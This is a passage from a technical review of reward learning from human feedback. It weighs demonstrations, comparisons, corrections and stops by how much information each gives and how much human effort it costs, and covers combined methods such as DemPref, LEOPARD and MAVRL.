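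The main drawback is the need for bounds. If the friends' bounds are 3 and 2 instead of 2 and 1, the learner can only narrow $w$ to between 1 and 2.5. Bounds that are too strict are more dangerous because they can exclude the true value without any warning. This happens with a bound of 1 for the friend on A and 2 for the friend on C, which gives a range from 1 to 1.5. With a bound of 1 for each friend, no value of $w$ fits, which at least shows that something is wrong.

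Each bound is also measured in units of the reward the learner is trying to find, so whoever sets it must already know something about that reward. If nobody does, the researchers suggest starting with loose bounds and tightening them while monitoring performance on separate validation data. This monitoring requires another way to tell good behaviour from bad, such as asking people to judge it.

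## What a limited amount of human effort buys

Every request to a person takes up their time, so a learner with a limited amount of that time has to weigh how much an answer teaches against how long it takes to give. Suppose again that $w$ is 0.5, 2 or 4 with equal probability, and that the walker makes no mistakes. One demonstration then identifies $w$, because the walker takes route A if $w$ is 0.5, B if it is 2 and C if it is 4. The demonstration supplies all of the $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits that the learner lacks.

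A comparison has only two possible answers, so one comparison can't separate three values. The learner can start by asking about A and B. A third of the time the walker prefers A, which means that $w$ is 0.5 and no further question is necessary. Otherwise the learner asks about B and C to tell 2 from 4. The average number of questions is

$$\tfrac{1}{3} \times 1 + \tfrac{2}{3} \times 2 = \tfrac{5}{3}.$$

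Comparisons therefore take less time overall if a demonstration takes more than 5/3 times as long as a comparison. If a comparison takes 12 seconds, the two methods break even when a demonstration takes 20 seconds. Leading the robot along B takes far longer than that, at 6 minutes, but tracing B on a phone might take 10 seconds, which would make demonstrations faster.

Demonstrations become more valuable relative to comparisons as the number of possible values of $w$ grows, but only slowly. If $w$ could take 1,024 equally likely values, each with its own best route, one faultless demonstration would still be enough to identify it. The learner would need 10 comparisons, if each one halved the number of remaining values.

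These figures assume that the learner asks good questions. In the example with three values, a learner that asks about the three pairs in random order needs 1.89 questions on average instead of 1.67. The figures also assume that the person answers without error. When the person makes mistakes, a well-chosen comparison can be more informative than a demonstration.

### Few answers or many

Larian and colleagues compared four kinds of feedback in a small simulated grid. The reward depended on two features, the white and grey cells, so the set of feasible rewards was a wedge of a disc. The researchers measured how much of the disc this wedge covered after between 1 and 20 random examples of each kind of feedback, and repeated this 100 times. With five examples, demonstrations left the smallest set, followed by comparisons, corrections and stops, because a demonstration yields many inequalities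 and an example of any other kind yields only one.

Corrections and stops soon added little, because a corrected route starts where the original did and a stop compares a route only with a shortened version of itself, so later inequalities tended to repeat earlier ones. Comparisons kept shrinking the set, and with 15 to 20 of them it was nearly as small as with demonstrations. Demonstrations left the smallest set at every measured budget up to 20, although Larian and colleagues describe comparisons as overtaking them as the budget grows. A single demonstration already made the set very small, and in this grid it shrank the set about as much as 15 or 20 random comparisons. A learner that chose its comparisons carefully would presumably need fewer.

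With unlimited data the order changes, and comparisons leave the smallest set, followed by corrections, demonstrations and stops. For example, demonstrating route B limits $w$ to between 1 and 3. Repeating the demonstration adds nothing, because a faultless demonstration doesn't reveal which of the rejected routes is better. Comparing every pair also reveals that the walker prefers C to A, which raises the lower limit to 5/3. The robot can then infer that B is better than the 4.5-minute shortcut, which it couldn't learn from any number of demonstrations on the old paths.

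Larian and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons leave a strictly smaller feasible set than unlimited feedback of any other kind. Comparisons can never leave a larger set, because every inequality that a demonstration, correction or stop provides could also come from a comparison. But the set is not always smaller. If A and B are the only routes, showing B and preferring B to A both mean that $w$ is at least 1. Even with all three routes, a walker with $w = 4$ shows C, which requires $w$ to be at least 3. The full ranking adds that B is better than A, but this requires only that $w$ be at least 1, so it doesn't shrink the set.

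The proof excludes such cases by assuming, in the appendix, that at least one comparison provides information the other kind of feedback can't. "Strictly smaller" therefore nearly restates the assumption. For corrections, the assumption requires at least two starting places. If every walk starts at home, unlimited corrections are as good as unlimited comparisons.

The theorem also assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that people never make mistakes. Unlimited comparisons would take a lot of human effort, since even 1,000 trajectories make 499,500 pairs.

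### Choosing where to ask

Repeating a demonstration from home wastes the walker's time, while a walk from the school or the shop can narrow $w$ further. Larian and colleagues use this idea to extend Brown and Niekum's set-cover method to several environments. Their version repeatedly picks the environment that can provide the most missing inequalities, until the chosen environments can together provide all of them. It then picks individual demonstrations, comparisons, corrections or stops within those environments in the same greedy way.

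The experiment compared chosen queries with the same number of queries spread at random over the environments. It used two families of 50 simulated grids, one plain and one with lava, and held back 10 grids in each family to test how well the learned reward transferred. With chosen queries, regret on the held-back grids was zero for all four kinds of feedback in the plain family and close to zero in the lava family. Random queries left some regret in every case. Chosen queries also used fewer environments, averaging 4.9 rather than 6.2 for demonstrations and 8.9 rather than 11.0 for stops.

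Random stops worked better than random comparisons in the lava grids, although comparisons had worked better in the small grid. The penalty was 8 for stepping on lava and 1 for each unit of distance from the goal, so the learner mainly needed to learn about lava. People stop a robot when it is about to do something bad, which here nearly always meant entering lava. Two randomly drawn routes rarely differed in how much lava they touched, so most comparisons gave the learner no information about it. Similarly, a comparison of two paved paths gives no information about $w$, and a learner that picks its questions at random will ask many like it.

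Like the original, the method needs the true reward as an input, so it is a benchmark and can't be used to choose a learner's queries. No people took part, and the budget counted each query as one, so five demonstrations counted the same as five stops, however long a person would have taken to give them.

### How many answers theory asks for

With an error-prone walker, the learner has to estimate $w$ from frequencies. If it knows $\beta$, standard statistics gives the typical error after $n$ answers to the same question:

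$$\text{standard error of } w \approx \frac{1}{\beta\,\sigma\sqrt{n}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, across the walker's answers, of the metres of lawn on the route they pick. It is large when the options differ a lot in lawn and the walker is close to undecided between them. For a walker with $w = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, a standard error of 0.1 takes the following number of answers:

| What the walker does | Answers needed |
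| --- | --- |
| Compares A with C | 57 |
| Chooses from A, B and C | 167 |
| Compares A with B | 238 |
| Compares B with C | 509 |

Halving the error takes four times as many answers, whichever row the learner uses. The choice of question matters more than the choice between a comparison and a demonstration. A question with an obvious answer is nearly useless for this purpose. If one route is better by 10, the walker picks the worse one about once in 22,000 answers, so the learner finds out which route is better but not by how much.

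For demonstrations, Chakraborty and Ma (2026), in *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations*, study how many examples a learner needs to perform nearly as well as the demonstrator. The learner has a list of $N$ candidate rewards that includes the true one, and it may fall short of the demonstrator by at most $\epsilon$, except with probability $\delta$. The number of examples then grows in proportion to

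$$\frac{\log N + \log(1/\delta)}{\epsilon} \;\text{ if the demonstrator is optimal,} \qquad \frac{\log N + \log(1/\delta)}{\epsilon^2} \;\text{ if they may be arbitrarily bad.}$$

With 1,000 candidates, a tolerance of 0.01 and a 5% chance of failure, the first case requires about 990 examples and the second about 99,000, ignoring constant factors. Chakraborty and Ma credit the upper bounds to Joshi and colleagues (2026) and show that no method can avoid the second rate in general.

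Learning from an imperfect demonstrator can take many demonstrations because the demonstrator's bias toward good choices may be small. Suppose one of two paths is good and the other is bad, and a friend takes the good one 52% of the time. The learner needs to see about 1,700 walks for a 95% probability that the more frequent path is the good one, compared with one walk if the friend always took the good path.

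A learner that may give two answers and is scored only on the better one can avoid the problem by offering both. Chakraborty and Ma prove that with two or more answers, the number of examples needed grows only as $1/\epsilon$, however bad the demonstrator is. This could help a language model that offers several drafts, but not a delivery robot that has to pick one path.

Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, give a different kind of bound. They score each candidate reward by how far the expert's behaviour falls short of the best possible under that reward. A score of zero puts the reward in the feasible set, and a low score means that it almost fits. They prove that in environments with very many states a learner can't estimate the feasible set efficiently, even when the reward and the environment's dynamics are both linear in known features, but it can still estimate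 the scores. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and trajectories of $H$ steps, the number of samples their algorithm needs grows no faster than

$$\frac{H^3 S A}{\epsilon^2}\left(S + \log\frac{1}{\delta}\right),$$

apart from logarithmic factors. In a linear environment with $d$ features, $d$ takes the place of the number of states and actions. But these samples teach the learner how the environment works. They are the robot's own trips, which it could make at night without involving the walker at all.

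These numbers measure different things, so they cannot be compared directly. The 57 comparisons are for estimating a weight. The 990 demonstrations are for matching somebody's performance, and may never identify the reward. Lazzati and colleagues' formula counts exploration by a machine. The bounds also describe the hardest cases and omit constants that could change the totals many times over. Judging whether an hour of demonstrations is more useful than an hour of comparisons would require a shared target, such as regret in a new environment, and a measurement of how long each demonstration or comparison takes. Even then, some ambiguities about the reward would remain however much effort people put in.

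### What an answer costs in practice

Comparisons can be quick. Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that the 900 comparisons of short clips that Christiano and colleagues used to train a backflip took less than an hour, or under 4 seconds each.

People judging longer videos were much slower. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026), a study of assistive robots for people with paralysis, participants completed about 41 comparisons in 30 minutes, or one every 44 seconds, and became severely fatigued. Comparing every pair would have taken 153 comparisons per context, or nearly two hours at that pace. When participants could instead say or type their opinion of the robot's behaviour, they used 73 words on average.

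By the 5/3 rule, a demonstration must take less than 7 seconds to compete with 4-second comparisons, but can take up to 73 seconds to compete with 44-second ones. Tracing a route on a phone in 10 seconds would be too slow to compete with the 4-second comparisons but well within the limit for the 44-second ones.

The person may also have to wait for each question. In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), the computer took about 45 seconds to generate each comparison, and several users complained about the delay. Users found it hard to steer the robot, yet they did not rate the system, which combined demonstrations with comparisons, as easier than one that used demonstrations alone. Faster computers would presumably shorten the wait, but there will always be some delay if the system chooses each question after seeing the last answer.

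Some kinds of answer are more tiring to give than others, so time alone doesn't measure the effort involved. Koppol, Admoni and Simmons, in *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans* (2021), recruited online workers and analysed results from 144 of them. Half worked with a game in which a spacecraft has to land between two flags. They flew it with the keyboard, gave a video of a landing a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, picked the better of two videos, and marked the best part of one video with a slider. The other half did equivalent tasks with image captions. Throughout, participants also had to press a key whenever a circle turned pink. Their reaction times were used to gauge mental effort, because people react more slowly when their main task takes more thought.

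Marking the best part was the most mentally demanding and least usable method in both halves of the study. Demonstrations and thumbs-up ratings were the least demanding and most usable. These results count against the common assumption that comparing is less work than demonstrating, and they fit White and colleagues' finding that ratings take less effort than comparisons. But the demonstrators had only four keys to press, and people can find a task easy and still do it badly. Hong and colleagues' players often crashed in a similar game.

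Guiding a robot arm by hand is more physically demanding than answering comparisons. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) compared 12 people who answered comparisons with 12 from an earlier study who corrected an arm by moving it. Both groups completed the NASA Task Load Index, a standard workload questionnaire. Physical demand averaged 3.8 for those who answered comparisons and 31.7 for those who moved the arm (p = 0.002). Overall workload was 17.4 and 24.2, not a significant difference, and without physical demand the scores were 20.1 and 22.7. With groups this small, the study can't show that the mental effort is equal, only that any difference was too small to detect. The groups also took part in different studies, and the scores cover a whole session, not the effort per answer.

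The effort also depends on details of the design. In the same study, workload fell when the robot told people which feature it was unsure about. Demonstrations can also be made easier to give. In *Comparative Analysis of Programming by Demonstration Methods* (2024), 24 people made drawings either with a virtual marker or by guiding a robot arm, and reported significantly less workload with the marker. Both methods count as demonstration, so a general figure for the effort a demonstration takes would mean little.

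Kompatscher and colleagues gave each participant a €30 voucher for a session of about two hours. At €15 an hour, a 4-second comparison costs about 2 cents and a 44-second one about 18 cents, so 700 comparisons would cost €12 at the faster pace or €128 at the slower one. The real cost is higher because people also need instruction, and participants spent only 42 minutes of the session giving feedback.

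People who compare a language model's answers spend most of their time reading. If each answer is 300 words long and the labeller reads 240 words a minute, one comparison takes two and a half minutes. If an expert needs 15 minutes to write a good answer of the same length, writing is a better use of time only if the answer teaches the learner more than six comparisons would. An expert's higher hourly rate doesn't affect this ratio when the same expert would do either job. The ratio changes if checking an answer is as hard as producing one, as it may be for a long program or a mathematical proof.

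### Judging groups at once

Kompatscher and colleagues tried to get several comparisons from each human judgement. Their interface arranges up to about 200 video clips in a circular chart, with similar behaviour close together. The user selects two groups of clips and says which group is closer to the behaviour they want. If the groups contain $m$ and $n$ clips, the system draws $\max(m, n)$ pairs from them and treats each pair as a comparison. The team first used all $m \times n$ pairs, but robots trained that way often got stuck in mediocre behaviour.

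Ten people who worked with reinforcement learning spent 21 minutes with this interface and 21 minutes making ordinary comparisons. They produced 86.7% more preferences with the new interface, and 10.8% of those preferences contradicted the task's true reward, compared with 12.8% for ordinary comparisons. Robots trained with the new interface also scored higher, at 1,043 against 648, though with ten people this difference could be chance. Participants rated the new interface as more efficient but harder to use, and some found it more mentally demanding. Producing as many preferences with ordinary comparisons would take about 18 more minutes, so in a session this short, the new interface saves no time if it takes that much longer to learn.

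A preference inferred from a group judgement is also worth less than a separate answer. Suppose a walker with $w = 2$ sees A and the shortcut in one group, and B and C in the other. The rewards are −10 and −8.5 in the first group and −8 and −9 in the second, so the walker prefers the second group, which is better on average. The system might then infer two preferences, B over A and C over the shortcut. But the walker prefers the shortcut to C. If the learner takes the second inferred preference literally, it concludes that $w$ is at least 2.25, although the walker made no mistake.

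This is less likely when the clips in a group are very similar, which is one reason to arrange the chart by similarity. But in simulations by Kompatscher and colleagues that gave every method the same number of preferences, robots did worse with automatically chosen groups than with ordinary comparisons (p = 0.035).

Simulated users who chose their own groups did better than that, and slightly but not significantly better than with ordinary comparisons. They chose groups using the true reward, because the simulation assumed that people can recognise clips of good, middling and bad behaviour in the chart. Real people in the study followed the system's suggestions about two thirds of the time, as the researchers had asked them to. It is therefore unclear how much of the benefit comes from people choosing well and how much from the larger number of preferences.

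### What logs save and what they add

Logs avoid most of these costs. The taxi drivers in Ziebart and colleagues' data covered more than 100,000 miles, which is 5,000 hours of driving at an average of 20 miles an hour. Collecting those hours as paid demonstrations would have cost €75,000 at €15 an hour.

The human effort moves to the modelling, because someone has to work out which routes each driver knew and whether a detour was chosen or forced by a closed road. A learner that wrongly assumes the walker with $w = 5$ knows about route C nearly rules out the true value of $w$ after five mornings. Asking whether the walker knows about C takes a few seconds, and the answer is more useful than another year of logs.

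Logs also contain little about unusual situations. Lazzati and colleagues give a separate bound for learners that have only recorded data. It is inversely proportional to how often the rarest situation in the data occurs, so it is 20 times higher if that situation occurs on one trip in 200 instead of one in 10. The guarantee doesn't cover situations that never occur in the log. If such a situation matters, requesting one example of it could be cheaper than waiting for it to occur.

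### Replacing people with a language model

A language model can also supply some of the answers. Merker and colleagues had one read a description of the task and estimate which features were irrelevant, so that the robot did not have to ask anyone whether an apple on the table mattered. An AI labeller goes further and answers the comparisons in place of a person. This removes most of the cost per answer, along with fatigue and the wait for people to be available.

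But the learner then estimates the reward implied by the model's answers. Suppose a model answers comparisons as if $w$ were 1.8, while the walker's true value is 2. As the model produces more labels, the estimate settles at 1.8, leaving an error of 0.2. The walker's own answers about A and C reach a typical error of 0.2 after about 14 comparisons, so unlimited labels from this model give about the same accuracy as those 14 answers. If the model answered as if $w$ were 1.95, unlimited labels would give the same accuracy as about 226 answers from the walker.

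Only the walker's answers can show which of these cases applies. Detecting an error of 0.2 with reasonable confidence requires a standard error of about 0.1, which takes the 57 comparisons of A and C. Those comparisons already give a better estimate of $w$ than a model with an error of 0.2 could, so AI labels make little sense for a single weight. They are more attractive when the reward has thousands of unknown parameters. A few hundred human answers can then show how often the model and the person agree, however many labels the model produces.

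Such a check covers only the kinds of question in the sample. A model whose answers match the walker's on ordinary paths may still be wrong about flower beds, and repeating the question won't reveal the error, because the model will probably make the same mistake each time.

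## Combining sources and choosing what to ask next

A learner can use more than one kind of data. After one walk along B, its belief is 22% for $w = 0.5$, 56% for 2 and 22% for 4, and it can aim a comparison at whatever the walk left unclear. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, built an algorithm called DemPref on this idea. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* improved its questions and added a rule for stopping. The resulting algorithm has four steps:

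1. Collect one or more demonstrations and compute a first belief about the reward weights.
2. For every pair of trajectories the learner could show, calculate how much the answer should reduce its uncertainty, and subtract the cost of asking.
3. If the result is negative even for the best pair, stop.
4. Otherwise ask about that pair, update the belief by Bayes' rule and return to step 2.

The first belief is

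$$b_0(w) \propto P(w)\,\exp\Big(\beta_D \sum_{\xi_D} r_w(\xi_D)\Big),$$

where the sum runs over the demonstrations and $\beta_D$ is the rationality coefficient for demonstrations. This is the choice formula without its denominator, which is hard to compute. But the denominator depends on $w$ too, and without it the learner ignores the routes the walker turned down. With $\beta_D = 1$, the walk along B would give $w = 0.5$ a probability of 80%, because B crosses a metre of lawn and so scores highest when lawn costs least. The robot would then take A. The researchers set $\beta_D$ to 0.02 in most of their tests, compared with 1 for comparisons, which limits the damage.

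### Choosing a question

The 2019 version chose questions by volume removal. After an answer, the learner multiplies each candidate's probability by the probability of that answer under that candidate. The candidates' probabilities added up to 1 before the answer, and the volume removed is the amount by which their total falls. If the learner expects the walker to pick the first of two options with probability $\bar p$, the expected volume removed is $2\bar p(1 - \bar p)$, which is highest when both answers are equally likely.

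However, both answers can be equally likely either because the learner doesn't know what the walker wants or because the walker has no preference. If the learner offers two copies of route A, the walker picks each half the time whatever $w$ is, so the question gets the best possible score even though the answer gives the learner no information about $w$.

Information gain separates the two cases:

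$$\text{gain} = H(\text{answer}) - \mathbb{E}_w\big[H(\text{answer} \mid w)\big].$$

$H$ measures uncertainty in bits. The first term is the learner's uncertainty about the answer, and the second is the uncertainty that would remain if the learner knew $w$. When the options are identical, the two terms are equal and the gain is zero. After the walk along B, with $\beta = 1$, the two rules score the possible questions as follows:

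| Question | Expected volume removed | Expected information (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A or A | 0.50 | 0 |
| A or C | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| B or C | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| A or B | 0.35 | 0.29 |

Even without the pair of identical options, volume removal ranks "B or C" above "A or B", although "A or B" would teach the learner more. Palan and colleagues use an approximation under which identical options remove no volume, which may partly explain why volume removal worked in practice.

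Questions with near-identical options are also a problem. Suppose a car is learning how fast its passenger likes to merge, somewhere between 20 and 30 mph. It could try to halve the range by asking the passenger to choose between 24.9 and 25.1 mph, but no passenger could tell the difference. Choosing questions by information gain avoids this problem because it accounts for the person's likely errors.

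*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* compared the rules on four simulated tasks, with 100 runs each, and learning was faster with information gain on all of them. The team then tested 15 people on two simulators and 12 on a real robot arm, mixing 15 questions from each rule in random order. People found the information-gain questions easier on every task (p < 0.005). On the simulators, they also reported fewer pairs they couldn't tell apart and preferred the behaviour learned with information gain. However, the researchers cite later work by Habibian and colleagues for the drawback that easy questions can make people think the robot has learned less than it has.

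### When to stop asking

The stopping rule measures the cost of a question in bits. If each question costs 0.3 bits, "A or C" is worth asking because it would gain 0.43 bits. If the walker answers C, the learner assigns a probability of 1% to $w = 0.5$, 64% to $w = 2$ and 35% to $w = 4$. The best remaining question, "B or C", would then gain only 0.15 bits, so the learner stops. It would continue if each question cost 0.1 bits.

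Someone has to decide how many bits a minute of the walker's time is worth. The researchers tuned a constant in the cost on 100 simulated people so that questioning ended once accuracy levelled off, then tested the rule on 100 others. It stopped at nearly the best moment, but they defined "best" as the highest total information minus total cost, which is what the rule tries to maximise. More information about $w$ also doesn't always lower regret. Finding out whether $w$ is 1.5 or 2.5 can provide a whole bit, but a robot with only routes A, B and C takes B in either case.

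The paper also claims that stopping is optimal exactly when the best next question has a negative value. The proof shows that asking several more questions could not then have a positive total value, but it assumes the questions are fixed in advance, whereas DemPref chooses each one after receiving the previous answer.

The stopping rule is a reasonable rule of thumb, but it can stop too early. Suppose a faultless walker's $w$ is 0.5, 1.25, 2 or 4, with equal probability. "A or C" separates the two lower values from the two higher ones and gains 1 bit. "A or B" and "B or C" each separate one value from the other three, which gains 0.81 bits. If "A or C" costs 1.05 bits and the others cost 0.9 each, every question costs more than it gains, so the rule stops. But once the walker has answered "A or C", one of the other two questions separates the two remaining values and gains a full bit. Together,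 the two questions gain 2 bits at a cost of 1.95.

### What a demonstration saves

Palan and colleagues measured how quickly the learner's weights came to match the true ones, with and without demonstrations, in three simulated tasks:

| Task | Questions after one demonstration | Questions alone for the same accuracy | Three demonstrations instead of one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Driving | 10 | 30 | Better at first |
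| Landing a spacecraft | 10 | 35 | Better |
| Reaching with a robot arm | 10 | 20 | Worse, but better than none |

They repeated each condition eight times. The paper describes runs of 25 questions, so the figures of 30 and 35 must come from longer runs or from extrapolation.

One demonstration therefore replaced between 10 and 25 questions. If each question took 45 seconds, the time participants in the later study waited for one, these would take 7.5 to 19 minutes, and most demonstrations would be worth requesting. If each took 4 seconds, the total would be 40 to 100 seconds, and a demonstration might not be worth requesting. The learner chose its questions by volume removal. With better questions, it would need fewer, so a demonstration would probably replace fewer too.

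The researchers explain the result for three demonstrations by saying that good demonstrations are harder to give with the robot arm, so extra ones made the learner confident in the wrong weights. But an optimisation program, not a person, produced these demonstrations from the true reward. The missing denominator may have contributed, since the error it causes grows with every demonstration.

A demonstration can still be useful after the learner has used it to form its first belief about the reward. In a variant called iterated correction, the learner shows the demonstration next to two new trajectories and asks for a ranking of all three. The top-ranked trajectory then takes the demonstration's place in the next question. This helped most when the demonstration was poor. In the driving task, ordinary DemPref needed far more than 25 questions to match what the variant learned from 10.

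Fifteen people then trained a real robot arm to reach a goal while staying low and avoiding a block. Each person used both Bayesian IRL with five demonstrations and DemPref with one demonstration and 15 questions. The researchers had picked these amounts because they gave similar accuracy with simulated people. Participants judged that the DemPref robot did the task better and preferred DemPref for future use (p = 0.02 for both), but they didn't rate it as easier (p = 0.30).

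The simulations hadn't included the difficulty of steering the arm by keyboard. In several cases IRL gave so much weight to avoiding the block that, when the block stood closer to the robot than it had in training, the robot didn't try to reach the goal. The study shows that a mixture can beat demonstrations alone when people demonstrate badly. It had no group that only answered questions, so it can't show whether the one demonstration helped. It also used volume removal, so it didn't test what people would think of DemPref with information gain.

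### Whether demonstrations should come first

*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* includes a theorem that collecting demonstrations before questions gives at least as much information as the reverse order. The reasoning is that a demonstration provides the same information whenever it arrives, while the learner can choose a better question after seeing the demonstration. This is correct for a single question.

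It can fail for a series of questions, because DemPref chooses them greedily, looking only one question ahead. Suppose a faultless walker minds grass with a probability of 70% and, independently, minds hills with a probability of 70%. One walker in three is patient, and a demonstration on a flat, paved route shows whether this one is. The learner can ask two of three questions:

- whether the walker minds grass;
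- whether the walker minds hills;
- whether the walker would take a long detour to avoid a path with both, which only a patient walker who minds both would do.

If the demonstration comes first and the walker is patient, the detour question looks best because the chance of a yes is 49%. But its answer overlaps with the answers about grass and hills, so the learner gains 1.50 bits from its two questions instead of the 1.76 it would have gained by asking about grass and hills. If the questions come first, most walkers would refuse the detour, so the learner asks about grass and hills. Counting the demonstration, the learner gains an average of 2.59 bits across patient and impatient walkers with the demonstration first, and 2.68 with the questions first. A learner that planned both questions together would avoid the mistake, and the theorem would hold for it.

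In simulations, putting the demonstration first gave slightly better results on all four tasks. The researchers used a single demonstration because the difference became very small with more demonstrations. Starting with the demonstration is therefore a sensible default, though the order doesn't seem to matter much.

The theorem compares two orders of collecting the same data, so it can't establish that the demonstration was worth the time. A learner that skipped it could have asked more questions instead. If the walker is error-prone, for instance, a comparison of A with C can teach the learner more than a demonstration that takes equally long. The theorem also assumes that the learner can't choose what the person demonstrates. If the learner can request a walk from the school or from the shop, asking a few questions first might help it decide which to request.

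### Fitting one reward to everything

DemPref handles two kinds of data, and its reward is a weighted sum of known features. Newer methods accept more kinds of data and use neural networks. Brown and colleagues' LEOPARD algorithm turns all feedback into partial orderings. It ranks good demonstrations above all of the robot's behavior and demonstrations of what to avoid below it. It then fits a single reward to these orderings and to the comparisons, trains the robot, and repeats.

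The researchers tested LEOPARD on four simulated tasks, with 16 runs each, using simulated feedback. They compared it with two baselines, one that learned from demonstrations first and then from comparisons, and an earlier method for combining the two. LEOPARD scored higher than both on every task, for example 5,650 against 1,540 on Half Cheetah, a running task. The setup favored LEOPARD somewhat, because it also received rankings of the demonstrations, which the baselines couldn't use, and the researchers had set the amount of feedback so that LEOPARD would do moderately well.

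They also compared mixtures. Each mixture split the budget, so that "half of each" means half the comparisons and half the demonstrations:

| Feedback | Half Cheetah | Cliff Walking | Lunar Lander | Ant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comparisons only | 4,960 | −252 | −163 | 1,510 |
| Good demonstrations only | 5,020 | 580 | −34 | 3,000 |
| Half of each | 5,650 | 670 | −140 | 2,630 |
| Good and bad demonstrations | 2,870 | 883 | −169 | 754 |
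| All three | 3,640 | 514 | −120 | 1,580 |

(The full mixture is best on Cliff Walking according to the text, but good and bad demonstrations have the better reported scores.) Half of each was never far behind, so it is a safe choice when it isn't known which kind will work. But it beat good demonstrations alone on only two tasks, and by less than the uncertainty in the scores.

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, simulated six kinds of feedback in ten environments. These were ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions (which give a score to a group of similar situations and actions) and comparisons between such groups. They trained each reward model on 10,000 items of one kind. With error-free feedback, the two kinds that used groups generally gave the best results, though demonstrations did best on a swimming task.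 This result probably reflects the simulation more than it reflects human feedback, because each simulated description was the average true reward of its group, and nobody could supply 10,000 scores that accurate.

Metz and colleagues combine kinds of feedback by training a separate reward model on each and using the models as an ensemble. Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) argue in *MAVRL* that separately trained rewards can have different scales and shaping, so averaging them may give a meaningless result. Their method fits one reward to all the data. Each kind of feedback has its own formula for the probability of the data under a given reward, and the learner adds the logarithms of these probabilities. A neural network outputs an estimated reward for each action and the uncertainty in that estimate.

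Maps of the uncertainty in small grids show what each kind of feedback leaves open:

| Feedback | What it reveals well | What it leaves uncertain or gets wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Demonstrations | Rewards along the route shown | Most of the grid away from the route |
| Comparisons | Rough values over a wide area | Can overrate places that routes often pass through |
| Ratings | Where the goal is | Rewards around the goal |
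| Stops | Which areas are bad | What to do instead |

In the main experiment, each kind had its own fixed budget. In the grids, this was 64 comparisons, 64 ratings, 256 stops and one demonstration, so the combination had 385 items in all. A second experiment gave every combination the same total, which was 64 items, or 256 for Lunar Lander. All the feedback was simulated. A score of 100 means behaviour about as good as training on the true reward, and 0 means random behaviour:

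| Task | Best single kind, own budget | All four, own budgets | Best single kind, equal total | All four, equal total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grid with a cliff | 84.1 | 100.0 | 61.6 | 61.9 |
| Grid with sparse rewards | 95.0 | 100.0 | 70.0 | 52.9 |
| Grid with a trap | 78.3 | 95.3 | 74.5 | 46.3 |
| Acrobot | 99.7 | 97.9 | 99.8 | 99.8 |
| CartPole | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Lunar Lander | 115.7 | 93.5 | 115.7 | 112.4 |

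Much of the benefit of combining sources in the grids came from having more data. With the same total amount of data, all four kinds together never clearly beat the best single kind, and they did much worse in the trap grid. Some pairs did well, such as demonstrations with ratings, which scored 99.1 in the cliff grid and 88.2 in the sparse grid. The researchers chose how to divide each total by trying 125 to 200 settings and scoring them on the true reward, which a real learner doesn't have.

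The evidence for fitting one reward to all the feedback jointly is stronger. Averaging separately trained rewards scored 54.9 in the cliff grid, 47.3 in the trap grid and 59.9 on Lunar Lander, well below MAVRL, the joint method, with the same feedback. In the grids, an exact sampling method performed about as well as MAVRL or worse and took roughly 30 times as long. Unlike DemPref, MAVRL doesn't yet use its uncertainty to choose what to ask next.

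### When sources contradict each other

Fitting one reward to all the data assumes that every source reflects the same reward. The walker who likes the idea of sparing the grass violates this assumption. On the map, they pick C over B 73% of the time, as someone with $w = 4$ would. On the way to the station, they take B over C 73% of the time, as someone with $w = 2$ would. If the learner pools 100 answers and 100 mornings, each route is chosen half the time, and the learner estimates $w$ at 3.0 with a standard error of 0.14, which looks precise but matches neither source.

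Choosing wrongly between B and C lowers the reward by 1 whichever source is right, but B and C are equally good at $w = 3$, so the learner also treats the choice as if it does not matter. DemPref's stopping rule would make this worse, because another question has little expected value when the learner's belief is so narrow.

If the phone has logged 1,000 mornings, the pooled estimate moves to 2.2. The log gets more weight only because its data were easy to collect, and the extra mornings don't make it a better guide to what the walker wants from a robot.

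A learner can avoid this by estimating $w$ from each source before pooling. Here the two estimates differ by 2, about six times the standard error of the difference, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The learner should keep both values as possibilities, for instance with probability one half each, until the cause of the difference is clear.

Weighting each source by its reliability does not necessarily correct for bias. The choice formula already applies this weighting through $\beta$, but $\beta$ measures how consistent a person is, and a biased source can be very consistent. Suppose the walker answers calmly at home, with $\beta = 3$, and picks C over B 95% of the time. Rain and late starts make their walks less consistent, with $\beta = 1$. From 100 answers and 100 walks, with the correct values of $\beta$, the learner infers $w = 3.5$ and the robot takes C. If the walks show what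 the walker wants, weighting by reliability has moved the estimate further from the truth.

Calibrating $\beta$ on a made-up reward, as Ghosal and colleagues do, wouldn't detect this either. If the learner tells a walker to count a metre of lawn as 2 minutes, the walker will apply that number carefully, and their tendency to overstate how much they care about grass won't show.

Baur and colleagues describe MAVRL as removing the need to choose how much each kind of feedback should count. The choice is still there in the values of $\beta$ and similar settings, which in their main tests matched the simulated people. They also tested what happens when one source is much noisier than the learner assumes. In the cliff and sparse grids, the scores were:

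| Source that was noisier than assumed | That source alone | All four sources |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comparisons | 47 and 20 | 90 and 90 |
| Ratings | 30 and 30 | 100 and 100 |
| Stops | 29 and 20 | 100 and 90 |
| Demonstrations | 15 and 10 | 38 and 50 |
| All of them | – | 43 and 50 |

The other sources made up for bad comparisons, ratings or stops, but not for bad demonstrations. One reason may be that a demonstration counts as a long series of confident choices, so if the learner overestimates its reliability, the other sources can't easily outweigh it. This matters for robots that are hard to steer, because demonstrations are then the least reliable source. LEOPARD could have the same problem. If the walker demonstrates route C because the controls are too coarse for B, and the robot later manages B by itself, LEOPARD still ranks C above B.

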